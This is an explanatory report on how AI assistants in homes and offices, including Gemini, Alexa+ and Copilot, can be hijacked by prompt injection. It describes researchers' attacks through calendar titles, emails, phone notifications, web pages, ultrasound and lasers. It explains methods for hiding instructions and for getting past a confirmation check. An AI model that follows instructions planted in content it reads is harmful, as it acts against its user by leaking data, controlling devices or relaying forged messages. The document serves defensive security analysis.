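# AI assistants in smart speakers, thermostats and scheduling apps: how everyday products widen the attack surface

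## What home and office assistants read, and what they may do

An AI assistant is a product that uses a large language model to answer a person's requests and call tools on that person's behalf. A tool is any function the software can run for the model, such as reading a calendar, setting a thermostat or opening a web address. Examples of AI assistants include Amazon's Alexa+, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Apple's Siri and Samsung's Bixby. People use them on speakers, phones, televisions, refrigerators and office computers.

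A product's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can feed input to it or get something out of it. For a household gadget, that used to mean open network ports, weak passwords and unpatched software. Adding a language model makes ordinary writing part of the attack surface, because an email, a meeting title or a shared document can carry instructions that the model follows using the user's permissions, often without the user noticing.

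### From fixed commands to planned steps

In the voice assistants of the 2010s, software turned speech into text, a classifier picked the closest command from a list that developers had written in advance, and a further step filled in details such as the song, the number of minutes or the day. Conventional code then carried out the command. Users learned to phrase their requests to fit the list, and Amazon (2026) now describes what they used to say to Alexa as "simple, formulaic requests". When such an assistant read out a meeting title, the title passed from the calendar to the speech synthesiser as a string of characters, and no component treated it as an instruction.

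Amazon replaced this design in Alexa+ with one that runs on language models, some from its own Nova family and some from the AI company Anthropic. Mynavi News' *生成AI搭載「Alexa+」が日本上陸。プライム会員は追加料金なし、PCブラウザにも対応* (2026), a report on the Japanese launch, describes a user remarking that it has got hot and the assistant adjusting the air conditioner. No developer had to list that sentence in advance, because the model infers the action from the remark. This is convenient, but the model can do the same with any other text it is given, whoever wrote it.

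### One question about a calendar

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini assistants handled requests in early 2025. Other assistants of this kind work in much the same way. One model, the orchestrator, receives a request (for example, "What is on my calendar?"), plans a series of tasks and passes each to a specialised agent, which has tools for a single service such as Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive or Google Home.

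1. The software puts the question into the model's context, which is all the text, sound and images the model has before it when it produces its next output. The context already holds the vendor's standing instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some facts that the user once asked the assistant to remember.
2. The orchestrator produces a plan with one task in it: get the day's events from the calendar agent.
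3. The calendar agent calls a tool, and the calendar service returns the matching entries with their titles, times and places.
4. The software adds those entries to the context, alongside the question.
5. The orchestrator generates its next output from everything now in the context. Usually that is a sentence for the user. It could equally be another tool call, and the software would run it.

Outside text enters at step 4. The user wrote some of the entries, but others may be invitations from a client, a dentist's office or a stranger, and the sender of an invitation writes its title. Untrusted content is anything in the context that someone other than the user or the vendor could have written or altered.

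The user in this example only wanted to hear a list, but the model that composes the list can also access the mail, the files and the heating. Nassi and colleagues exploited this kind of access to make Gemini open the windows of an apartment. The untrusted text also remains in the conversation, which serves as the assistant's short-term memory, so a title that came in with one question can still affect the output several requests later.

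### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Planting instructions in a model's input is called prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026).

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, someone types a message that makes a shop's chatbot grant a discount, and the shop bears the loss. Indirect prompt injection, which emerged in 2023, targets the user instead. An attacker with no access to the assistant plants instructions in a web page, document or email, and the assistant later reads them into its context while handling the user's request. Brodt and colleagues point out that this scales very well for the attacker, since a single poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

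In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. It describes a hypothetical recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in the CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives the hidden line along with the recruiter's request and may follow it.

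Brodt and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its training makes it refuse. The difference matters a good deal for home assistants, because turning on the boiler or deleting a meeting is an ordinary household request. The model has no trained refusal for an attacker to overcome, so injection alone may be enough.

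An assistant would be safe from all of this if its model treated retrieved text only as material to report on. But a language model receives all its text as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The vendor's rules, the user's question and the stranger's meeting title are all in that sequence. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give more weight to the vendor's and the user's. But the labels are tokens too, and they work only as well as the training did. They make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction but cannot rule it out, and an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until the model follows it.

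Another difficulty, which better training would not remove, is that users often want outside text to lead to action. Amazon advertises that Alexa+ can take the dates out of a school's email and put them in the family calendar, and someone might reasonably ask an assistant to do whatever a colleague's message requests. In such cases the sender's words are supposed to influence what the assistant does. The model then has to work out which influence the user would have wanted, and the wording of the message alone is not always enough to determine that.

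### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written web shop inserts whatever a visitor types into the search box directly into a query. If the visitor types SQL code, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything stored there. This attack is called SQL injection, and security professionals have known about it for nearly thirty years.

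The comparison is sound as a diagnosis. In both cases, a developer combines trusted instructions and untrusted input into one piece of text and passes it to something that acts on the result. David C acknowledges the resemblance, and Brodt and colleagues trace the two attacks to essentially the same root cause.

The comparison with SQL injection does not extend to the remedy. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a query with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's words separately, as values for the blanks. The database fixes what the query does before it processes the values, so nothing a visitor types can become a command. This works because a database handles instructions and data differently, which a language model does not. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'", and concludes that prompt injection may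 never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

David C suggests comparing language models to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can normally repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", by which he means that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can do. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong component.

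David C argues from how the models work, and he hedges accordingly ("may never", "a good chance"). His argument undercuts the hope for a single, complete fix, which people with a background in web security tend to expect when they hear the word "injection". It does not show how often attacks succeed against a particular product, and he accepts that marking out untrusted text makes injection harder.

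Brodt and colleagues also object to the comparison because the two attacks can do different damage. They class the effects of SQL injection as confined to the database, whereas prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to access. This distinction is probably a little too sharp, since David C notes that some SQL injections let an attacker run code as the database server. But they are right that the assistant's permissions limit the damage. An injected instruction can also arrive in an image or a sound, whereas SQL injection needs text. The results of prompt injection vary from one attempt to the next, so an attack may fail for no visible reason, and a defence that held in testing may fail later.

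David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet protected themselves. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults made the attack rare. He fears that generative AI is heading the same way, with companies building it into most applications before thinking about injection.

### What the assistants reach in late 2026

When a system calls tools based on a model's output, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Home and office assistants now have many such tools.

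Amazon publishes the most detail about its assistant. Alexa+ opened to all US customers in February 2026, at no extra charge for Amazon Prime members. It can order takeaway food, reserve tables, book rides and arrange home repairs, and it works with Ring security cameras to alert users to unusual patterns. The newest Echo Dot speaker, which Amazon (2026) announced on 28 October, contains a hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats. A larger model has a camera, which lets Alexa recognise a cereal box and help reorder the cereal.

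Amazon also invites Alexa+ users to share documents, photos, emails and messages for the assistant "to remember, summarize, or act on". Alexa+ takes event details from sources that Amazon lists, including emails, invitations, school flyers and a photo of a concert poster.

Amazon limits the email that Alexa+ can read and send. According to Amazon's help page *About Share with Alexa+*, the assistant recognises emails sent from addresses tied to the user's profile. A stranger's text therefore has to reach it through the user, typically as a forwarded message, which comes from the user's address but still contains the stranger's words. Outgoing email is more restricted. According to Amazon's *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+*, the assistant writes only to the user's contacts, and the user reviews and confirms the draft before it is sent.

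Mynavi News reports that conversations with Alexa+ also carry over from one device to another. Text that a user shares on a laptop may therefore still be part of the conversation when someone talks to the kitchen speaker.

For the other home platforms, Shivam, in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, gives a useful overview from September 2026, though much of it rests on the companies' own descriptions:

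- Google's Gemini for Home works through Google Home, the platform to which a household connects its devices. The Gemini assistants that Nassi and colleagues examined could also search a user's mail, calendar and files and control parts of the phone, with more tools on some devices than on others. Google has begun to let outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT into Google Home as well.
- Apple's Siri AI draws on personal context and takes actions across the apps on an iPhone. Apple's Home app is gaining the ability to describe what a security camera has recorded and to search the footage. European users may have to wait, since the German blog mobiFlip, in *Amazon startet mit Hardware ganz neu durch*, reports that Apple is withholding Siri AI there because of a dispute with the EU.
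- Samsung spreads the work between Bixby, its SmartThings platform and the appliances themselves, which include air conditioners, televisions, refrigerators and washing machines. The appliances can adjust their behaviour to the food in the house or to how people sleep.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office counterpart, draws on the emails, meetings, chats and documents that an employee already has permission to open, and uses them to draft replies and documents. It does not control appliances such as boilers, but it reads company correspondence, much of which comes from outside the company.

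Amazon's user figures are easy to misread because they count different things. The company says that "tens of millions" of people joined the Early Access programme for Alexa+ before the American launch. In October 2026 it wrote that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences", which could include more than Alexa+. Another circulating figure, 400 million, counts people who used the shopping assistant formerly named Rufus over twelve months, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026). It is therefore a poor guide to how many people have an assistant connected to their front door.

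At the Alexa+ launch event in Japan, an Amazon manager said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in the country within a year, according to a news site's transcript, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). Alexa+ was not yet open to Japanese users during that year, so Alexa was already controlling lamps and air conditioners there before the language model arrived.

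### How each connector multiplies the paths

A connector is a link that gives an assistant access to another service's data or controls. Users tend to add connectors one at a time and judge each by what it does on its own. The attack surface grows faster than the number of connectors, because every source an outsider can write to may be able to trigger every action the assistant can take.

A hypothetical assistant reads emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, all of which outsiders can write. It can send an email, change an event, open a web address, start a video call and save a note to its memory. Each pairing of one of the four sources with one of the five actions is a path for an attack, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 paths.

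| The assistant | Sources outsiders can write to | Actions | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| With a thermostat connector | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| With a messaging connector as well | 5 | 9 | 45 |

The thermostat connector adds three actions, for example setting the temperature, switching the mode and changing the schedule. This creates twelve new paths, because each of the four existing sources can now trigger each of these actions. An email that could previously affect only other office functions can now change the heating. A buyer might still think the connector harmless because it brings in no new text from strangers. The messaging connector adds only one source and one action, but it creates thirteen paths, because an incoming message can trigger any of the eight older actions, each of the four older sources can trigger an outgoing message, and an incoming message can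 trigger an outgoing one. In general, adding one source and one action to an assistant with m sources and n actions creates m + n + 1 new paths.

These illustrative figures give an upper bound on direct paths from one source to one action, because real products block some of them. Google, for instance, does not let outside agents unlock doors through its home platform. The count also treats all paths alike, although a stranger who can turn up the heating gains much less than one who can send mail in the owner's name. The count still helps compare restrictions. In the 45-path assistant, disabling one action closes five paths, while keeping one source of outside text away from the tools closes nine.

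## Invitations, emails, files and notifications as ways in

A channel is a route by which untrusted content reaches the assistant. Most channels in a home or office carry text. They differ in who can send content through them unasked, which parts of it the model receives, and how much of it the user sees. The table compares five channels, using Google's Gemini as the example.

| Channel | Who can write to it unasked | What the assistant reads | Request that causes the reading | What the user sees |
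|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the user's email address, if the calendar settings allow it; otherwise people the user knows | Title, time, attendees, description | "Am I free on Saturday?" | A short list of events, or only the answer |
| Email | Anyone with the address | Subject, and the body for a summary | "Do I have any new emails?" | A list or summary, unless they open the original |
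| Shared file | Anyone who can share a file with the address | File name, and the contents if the user asks about them | "Show me my recent documents" | A name in a list |
| Phone notification | Anyone who can make an app on the phone raise one | Sender's name and message text | "Read my notifications" | Often nothing, because the assistant reads aloud |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | The text of the page | "Summarise this page" | The page as the browser displays it |

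### Calendar invitations

Nassi and colleagues fitted all the instructions for most of their attacks on Gemini into the titles of meeting invitations, and they needed to know only the victim's email address. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* covers an attack by the security company Miggo that used the longer description field. Gemini reads an event's title, time, attendees and description together, so an attacker can put instructions in any field that accepts free text.

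The planted event stays on the calendar and has no effect until the user asks about their schedule. The question doesn't have to be about that event. Android Authority gives the example "Am I free on Saturday?", which makes Gemini go through all the events, including the planted one.

Users have little chance of noticing the malicious instructions. According to Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices*, Gemini displays only five events and puts the rest behind a "Show more" button, although the model reads them all. An attacker may therefore send up to six invitations and put the instructions in the last. Opening the event might not help either. Miggo worded its instructions to resemble a request any user could make, and Gemini gave the victim a harmless reply while copying details of private meetings to a place the attacker could read. Google has since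 fixed the flaw.

Criminals were already using calendars to target people before AI assistants became targets. Rapid7's *When Your Calendar Becomes the Compromise* (2025) describes phishing campaigns that put events with malicious links into people's calendars, in some cases without any action by the recipient. Those campaigns still need a person to click the link, but an assistant that reads the calendar can process the invitation's text without anyone clicking.

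### Google Calendar's three settings

Whether a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar depends on a setting called "Add invitations to my calendar". Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* gives three options:

- **From everyone.** Google Calendar adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address.
- **Only if the sender is known.** It adds an invitation automatically if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has interacted with the user before. Other invitations arrive by email only.
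- **When I respond to the invitation in email.** It adds an event only after the user has answered the email.

The first option helps an attacker because it removes the only step at which the user could refuse the event. Once the attacker sends an invitation, the event appears on the calendar, and the assistant reads the planted text the next time the user asks about their week. The other two options keep a stranger's event off the calendar until the user takes some action to allow it.

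These stricter options protect much less against people the user knows. A colleague in the same organisation automatically counts as known. A former partner is probably still in the user's contacts, and would count as known from past messages anyway. Nassi and colleagues expect some attackers to come from this group, such as a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the user is, or a former friend who wants the windows open for a burglary. To make such a person unknown again, the user has to delete them from their contacts or block them, which few people would think of doing to protect their calendar. The third option treats everyone alike, but people generally accept meetings from colleagues, and accepting puts the planted text on the calendar.

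Google's definition of a known sender includes anyone the user has "previously interacted with", so an attacker who first gets a reply to an innocent email may then be able to add events to the user's calendar.

Google built the known-sender option to deal with spam. It announced the option in July 2022 in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*, noting that invitations from unknown senders would still arrive by email. That is sensible for spam, because email has filters, but less satisfactory when an assistant also reads the mailbox, because it can still read the stranger's words there. The setting also applies only to new invitations, so events already on the calendar stay there.

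It is unclear how many people have the permissive setting. Nassi and colleagues assume that most users never change the default and that the default favours the attacker. But Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* describes a default in which a grey banner marks an unknown sender's event as not yet added, and Figueiredo, in a help article for the scheduling service Zeeg, writes that the known-sender setting is on by default for some users. In January 2026, *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) still described invitations as often appearing on the calendar as soon as they arrive. The default has probably varied between accounts and over time, and administrators can set it for a whole organisation. An attacker cannot count on the permissive setting, but sending invitations to many people takes almost no effort, and some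 of those people will have it.

Users also get conflicting advice. Calendly and Zeeg, which want their customers' bookings to show up, explain how to switch to "From everyone". The New School's *Manage Invitations in Google Calendar*, a university guide for staff and students, advises against that setting and recommends the third option. Google warns that the known-sender option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, and Nassi and colleagues think this could deter people from choosing it.

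### Email and shared files

Email has no equivalent of the calendar setting. Anyone with the address can send a message. Spam filters catch much of the spam, but they have little to detect in a single message with no link or attachment. Google lists summarising and finding information in Gmail and Google Drive among Gemini's everyday uses, so people have a reason to let the assistant read both.

Nassi and colleagues put their instructions in an email's subject line, which Gemini reads when a user asks about recent emails. They used this method to start a Zoom video call on the victim's phone. The victim did not have to open the message, so the usual advice about not opening suspicious emails would not have protected them.

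The body of an email offers more room for an attacker's instructions and better ways to hide them. A sender can write in white on a white background or set the font size to zero, so the recipient sees blank space while the model may receive the words. Another method, ASCII smuggling, uses characters that computers store but do not display. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers a demonstration of this method against Gemini that could affect emails and calendar events. Google declined to fix the vulnerability. The monitor classes the case as an incident on weak grounds, because the entry bases its claim of "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm" on a working demonstration and does not identify a victim.

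An attacker can use either the name of a shared file or the text inside it. The name appears in the recipient's list of documents as soon as someone shares the file, and the assistant reads the text if the user asks for a summary. Unlike an email, a shared file can change after the user has checked it, because anyone with permission to edit can add a line later.

There is less evidence about files than about invitations. Nassi and colleagues name shared documents as one of their three sources, but the text of their paper attributes the demonstrations of spam, phishing and abusive replies to calendar titles, while the summary table attributes them to a Google Doc. They also consider requests for recent documents less common than requests for recent emails or upcoming meetings, so the assistant might take longer to read a planted file.

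### Web pages and public listings

Unlike the channels described so far, a web page does not require the attacker to find anyone's address. Android users can open Google's Gemini over a page, tap "Ask about page" and request a summary, and assistants that search the web may retrieve pages the user has never seen. A stranger can write such a page, or add text to someone else's page on sites that accept reviews or comments.

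Users can inspect a web page more easily than a notification read aloud, since the page is often open in front of them. But a page's styling can hide sentences from visitors, and a model that works from the underlying text may still receive them.

Nassi and colleagues expect attackers to use public listings in the same way, though they did not demonstrate this. For example, someone could create a fraudulent restaurant on Google Maps with instructions in its name, which the assistant would read when a user nearby asks where to eat. Attackers can target people less precisely with a listing than with an invitation, because they cannot choose who will ask, but a listing could reach many people whose addresses they don't have.

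### Phone notifications

An Android phone gathers messages from different apps into one list of notifications. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* explains that Gemini can read and reply to these notifications through Utilities, a component that works with Gemini automatically on Android. Users can disconnect Utilities, and some of its functions need extra permissions.

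In June 2026, the security company SafeBreach published *Gemini's Secret Affair*, a study of what this makes possible. Or Yair, the researcher, had worked with Nassi and Cohen on the invitation attacks. He wanted to know whether the defences Google added after those attacks would hold if the text arrived another way.

Attackers can plant instructions in a notification much as they can in a calendar title. In the basic attack, the attacker sends the victim a message containing the instructions, for example on WhatsApp, and the phone shows a notification. When the victim asks Gemini to read out the notifications, the instructions enter Gemini's context along with all the other waiting messages.

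Yair names WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS, Instagram and Messenger as possible routes, but any app that can raise a notification would work. The attacker does not need to get a malicious app onto the phone (The Hacker News, 2026), so avoiding such apps gives users less protection than they might expect. Gemini can read Slack messages that the phone displays as notifications, even if the user has never connected Slack to Gemini.

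SafeBreach exaggerates when it calls the resulting attack surface "effectively infinite". Some apps are more open to strangers than others, though the study does not compare them on this point. Anyone who knows a user's phone number can send them an SMS, whereas a Slack message normally comes from someone in a shared workspace. Still, blocking the channel app by app would mean reviewing every app on the phone, so a user would probably do better to stop Gemini from reading notifications altogether.

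Yair first used the channel to change what Gemini told the user. He could make it report an invented error and ask the user to click a link. He then had it announce a WhatsApp message that nobody had sent, in which the victim's manager asked for research documents to be uploaded to a particular folder. This version requires the attacker to know the manager's name.

A second version of the attack does not require the attacker to know any of the victim's contacts. When Gemini reads the planted text, the names of other people who have sent messages are already in its context. Yair's instructions had Gemini attribute the forged message to the first real sender it found there, so the victim hears a familiar name that the attacker never learns. The same text would therefore work on different people without research into their families or workplaces, and SafeBreach concludes that an attacker could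 target millions. The demonstrations do not test that claim. Each victim would still have to receive the message, ask Gemini to read the notifications and have a suitable sender among them, and the forged request would have to make sense coming from that person.

SafeBreach draws a more general lesson about trust, and its reasoning seems sound. Vendors tend to ask whether users trust the assistant too much, but an attacker who uses messages can also exploit users' trust in their friends and colleagues. Users don't usually have that kind of trust in a stranger's calendar event.

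Google's newer defences blocked the 2025 method of getting Gemini to use its tools every time Yair tried it. But Yair also got past a confirmation check, and could then make Gemini open the windows, start a Zoom call, change its long-term memory and schedule recurring tasks.

SafeBreach reported all this to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a filter meant to recognise malicious instructions, had stopped the attacks in the study. The public learned of the attacks more than six months after the fix. Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu*, a Bosnian news report, says there is no evidence that real attackers used the flaw.

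The study shows that the attacks were possible on Yair's devices in 2025, but it gives no success rates for the methods that worked. News outlets covered it widely, including SecurityWeek in *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, but their reports rely on SafeBreach's account rather than independent tests. Even after the fix, Gemini still reads text from strangers when it reads notifications, so its safety depends on how well the filter recognises attacks with new wording.

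### Why a driver cannot easily check

Someone holding a phone can open the list of notifications and compare the sender's name and text, as supplied by the messaging app, with Gemini's spoken version. Yair argues that people are most likely to have Gemini read notifications aloud when they do not have the phone in their hand, for instance while driving. They then have only Gemini's version, in which the model generates both the message and the sender's name.

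Speech also hides small signs of fraud. The assistant reads real and forged messages in the same voice, and the listener can't see the profile picture, the earlier conversation or any odd spelling. The listener also can't reread a sentence that sounded strange, and a driver has to keep most of their attention on the road. A driver could ask Gemini to repeat the message, but it would draw on the same poisoned context.

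Yair thinks victims would very likely do what the forged message asks. That is plausible, but he did not test it on people who were unaware of the attack. Many of these forgeries would fail if the victim waited, because a driver who parks and opens WhatsApp will find no such message from the manager. A request to act immediately, by voice, is harder to guard against.

### What decides how dangerous a channel is

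A channel's risk depends mainly on whether strangers can write to it, whether the assistant reads it automatically, and whether the user can inspect what the assistant has read. A channel that is weak on all three counts is much riskier than one that is weak on only one. A document shared by a colleague, for example, may be hard to inspect, but strangers cannot write to it and the assistant usually opens it only on request.

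Assistants differ in how automatically they read incoming content. Nassi and colleagues call their invitation attack "1/2-click" because it needs a question from the user, but one that people ask several times a day. Some products, such as Apple's set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, summarise notifications as messages come in, without waiting for a question. Nassi and colleagues warn that attackers could target such features without any action by the user, though they did not demonstrate this. A summary is also less dangerous than an action if the model that writes it has no tools to call.

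Users have some control over the first two properties. They can choose a stricter calendar setting, and Captain recommends disconnecting Gemini from any app whose contents it does not need to read, though this makes the assistant less useful. They have much less control over inspection, because people ask for a summary to avoid reading the originals.

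## Sound, images and device data as ways in

An attacker needs an address to send someone an email or an invitation, but an assistant with a microphone or camera also picks up sounds and images from its surroundings, such as a television, a visitor's conversation or a sign held up to the doorbell. Researchers exploited this years before voice assistants ran on large language models. Their attacks had to deliver a command the assistant already recognised, and much of their work went into keeping the household from noticing.

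### Commands in ultrasound

People can hear sounds up to about 20 kHz. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) shifted recorded voice commands above that limit, and phones and speakers responded even though nobody in the room could hear the commands.

The attack relies on an imperfection in microphones. Ideally, a microphone's output is proportional to the incoming sound s. A real microphone also adds a little of the sound squared:

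output = A × s + B × s²

The device's response to a sound s includes the terms A × s and B × s², where A and B are constants that depend on the device. The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency f and varies its strength in step with the voice command m, so that s = (1 + m) × cos(2πft), where t is time. A filter in the device removes the first term because it is ultrasonic. The second term has a low-frequency part, B × (½ + m + ½m²), which contains the original command. The filter lets this part through because it lies in the range of ordinary speech.

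Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device and succeeded on nearly all of them, at distances between 2 and 175 cm. An Amazon Echo responded at up to 165 cm. Noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch recognised a silent command to turn on airplane mode every time in office noise, but only 30% of the time in street noise. In the same year, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reported 80% success against an Echo at 2 metres.

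An attacker cannot extend the range just by turning up the volume, because a powerful ultrasonic speaker distorts the signal too, and people nearby start to hear the command. Roy and colleagues increased the range to 7.6 metres by splitting the signal between many speakers, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

The most direct fix is a microphone that suppresses ultrasound. The DolphinAttack team found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack well. They also trained a classifier to recognise the distortion the attack leaves in recordings. It labelled all 14 test recordings correctly, but they were all of the same phrase, "Hey Siri", so the result is only early evidence that software could help.

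### Commands in laser light

In November 2019, researchers disclosed that microphones also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied a laser's brightness to match the waveform of a recorded command and aimed the beam at the microphone opening. The light creates an electric current in the microphone's chip and probably also makes the membrane vibrate. The device registers both effects as sound.

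This attack works from much further away. With a 5-milliwatt laser, about as powerful as a laser pointer, the team controlled a Google Home speaker and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. An Ecobee thermostat with Alexa built in responded at 70 metres. They counted a distance only if the device recognised each of the test commands three times in a row. In a more realistic test, they aimed a laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a windowsill 75 metres away, and the command worked through a closed double-glazed window. Phones and tablets needed a stronger laser, and the range fell to between 5 and 20 metres.

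The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim. Sugawara and colleagues think thick fabric over the microphone could block the light beam, and they propose a barrier inside the device that blocks light but lets sound travel around it. Software could also detect an attack by comparing the signals from several microphones, since a narrow beam reaches only one, but an attacker might defeat this with a wide beam. Owners can keep existing speakers out of view of windows.

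### A speaker that commands itself

In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) made an Echo Dot play a recording of the wake word and a command, which its own microphone picked up, so they needed no special transmitter. An attacker visiting the home could do this by pairing a phone with the speaker over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds. A remote attacker could instead get the user to open a malicious skill (Amazon's term for a third-party voice app) that plays an internet radio station.

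The Echo normally lowered its volume after recognising the wake word, which cut off longer commands. The team found a second flaw that kept the volume up over Bluetooth. They then switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, made phone calls in 11 of 15, changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9 and bought items in all 5.

Some of these actions were sensitive enough that the assistant asked the user to confirm them first. The attacker only had to add a "yes" to the recording about six seconds after the command, so spoken confirmation gives little protection against an attacker who can also supply the answer.

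The attack's main weakness is that people can hear the commands. In a test in three homes, everyone in the same room as the speaker heard them, but nobody heard them from beyond the next room. The team also tried disguising commands as music, but at most 2% of those ran in full. An attacker would probably do better to wait until the house was empty or everyone was asleep.

The team could also leave a malicious skill running that imitated Alexa. It captured all 41 requests the participants made. The participants noticed that the answers were slow, but only one restarted the device.

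Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity, but the official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), gives a score of 9.8 out of 10, or critical. Amazon told Threatpost that it had fixed the remote problem, in which the malicious skill used long silences to stay open. According to HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself*, the Bluetooth attack still worked after the patch, as did playing commands loudly on another speaker nearby.

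### Accidental wake-ups

A voice assistant can also start recording without an attacker. Its wake-word detector constantly compares incoming sound with the pattern of a word such as "Alexa". A similar phrase, or the same word spoken on television, can trigger it. Manufacturers can make the detector stricter, but it will then miss more genuine requests.

Esposito and colleagues suggest that a speaker should ignore any wake word in the audio it is playing. This would stop their attack, but not a wake-up caused by a separate television. Muting the microphone prevents both, but 16 of the 18 Echo owners in the team's survey rarely or never muted theirs.

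An accidental wake-up was often harmless with older assistants because the conversation that followed did not match any command. A language model can interpret much more of that conversation as a request.

### What a language model changes

The older attacks needed a valid command phrase, and a single misheard word could make them fail. Some of Esposito and colleagues' phone calls failed because the Echo got the number wrong. When the assistant uses a language model, an attacker no longer has to know the product's commands. The instructions can also include several steps or a condition, and they will often still make sense if the assistant mishears a word.

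Some assistants convert speech to text and give the model the transcript. The model then receives a spoken instruction as text, much like the title of a calendar invitation. A plain transcript leaves out the direction and quality of the sound, which might have shown that the words came from a television.

Other models process audio and images directly. This preserves more of the information in them, but it also lets an attacker hide instructions in the sound or picture itself. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues demonstrated this on two open-source models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023).

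*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey of the field, describes two types of attack from the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, both of which use an altered image or recording. In a targeted-output attack, the image or recording makes the model produce text the attacker has chosen. In dialogue poisoning, it changes how the model behaves for the rest of the conversation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that even a model with no connection to the outside world is vulnerable, because an unsuspecting user may give it the image or recording.

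These results do not transfer directly to home assistants. An attacker can inspect an open-source model's internals to calculate which small changes to an image will have the desired effect, but outsiders cannot inspect the models behind Gemini or Alexa+. Attacks that use visible text or ordinary speech do not require that access, and a camera that can recognise a cereal box may well be able to read a sentence printed on it. These attacks are therefore probably more practical against a commercial assistant.

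Later work has moved towards speech models and systems that can take actions. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) covers hidden audio injections against agents built on multimodal models, which handle sound or images as well as text. It cites an earlier attack by Ma and colleagues (2025) on SpeechGPT, a speech model. That attack was a jailbreak by attackers with access to the model's internals, so it provides little evidence about whether a stranger's recording could operate someone's thermostat.

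### PromptShield Home

In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish genuine commands from everything else a home's cameras and microphones pick up. They call the threat ambient multimodal prompt injection, in which a model mistakes sound, images or text in the surroundings for a user's command. A film character asking someone to turn off the lights could cause the same error as a burglar's recording, so the threat does not require an attacker.

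The researchers staged and recorded 17 video clips in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. For each clip, the system considered one possible action, such as turning off a light or calling a contact, and had to execute it, block it or ask the user. In 14 clips it was not supposed to act, for example because someone was talking to another person or because a yoga pose looked like a fall. The other three showed two genuine commands and a real fall. The test set also had two still images for checking whether a room was occupied, but the scores below exclude them.

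| System | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model, minimal prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model, three prompt versions | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Voting over three model outputs | 1 | 0 |
| Agents with specialist roles | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitration between two models | 1 | 1 |

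The models avoided most unsafe actions, but mainly because they hardly ever acted. The specialist agents were the most accurate, at 82%, because they blocked everything. Adding a transcript made the vision model less safe. The audio-visual model usually asked the user, but its decision changed between repeated runs for 16 of the 17 clips. Giving the vision model more video frames did not help it recognise the genuine commands, and in one injection scene it began executing an action it had previously blocked.

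Zhang and colleagues argue that homes should combine detectors with models. Choosing the better of the two for each clip would give 94% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the vision model alone. The 94% figure is weak evidence for their proposal. They recorded what a simple rule would do in each scene instead of running real detectors, and the rule always acted. If someone already knew the right answer, choosing between a system that always acts and one that never does would give 100%. The team did not build anything to make that choice, which is the hard part.

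Another proposal is to use a physical sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms. But all nine model configurations failed to raise the alarm for the real fall, so a model that could overrule the sensor might have blocked a genuine alarm.

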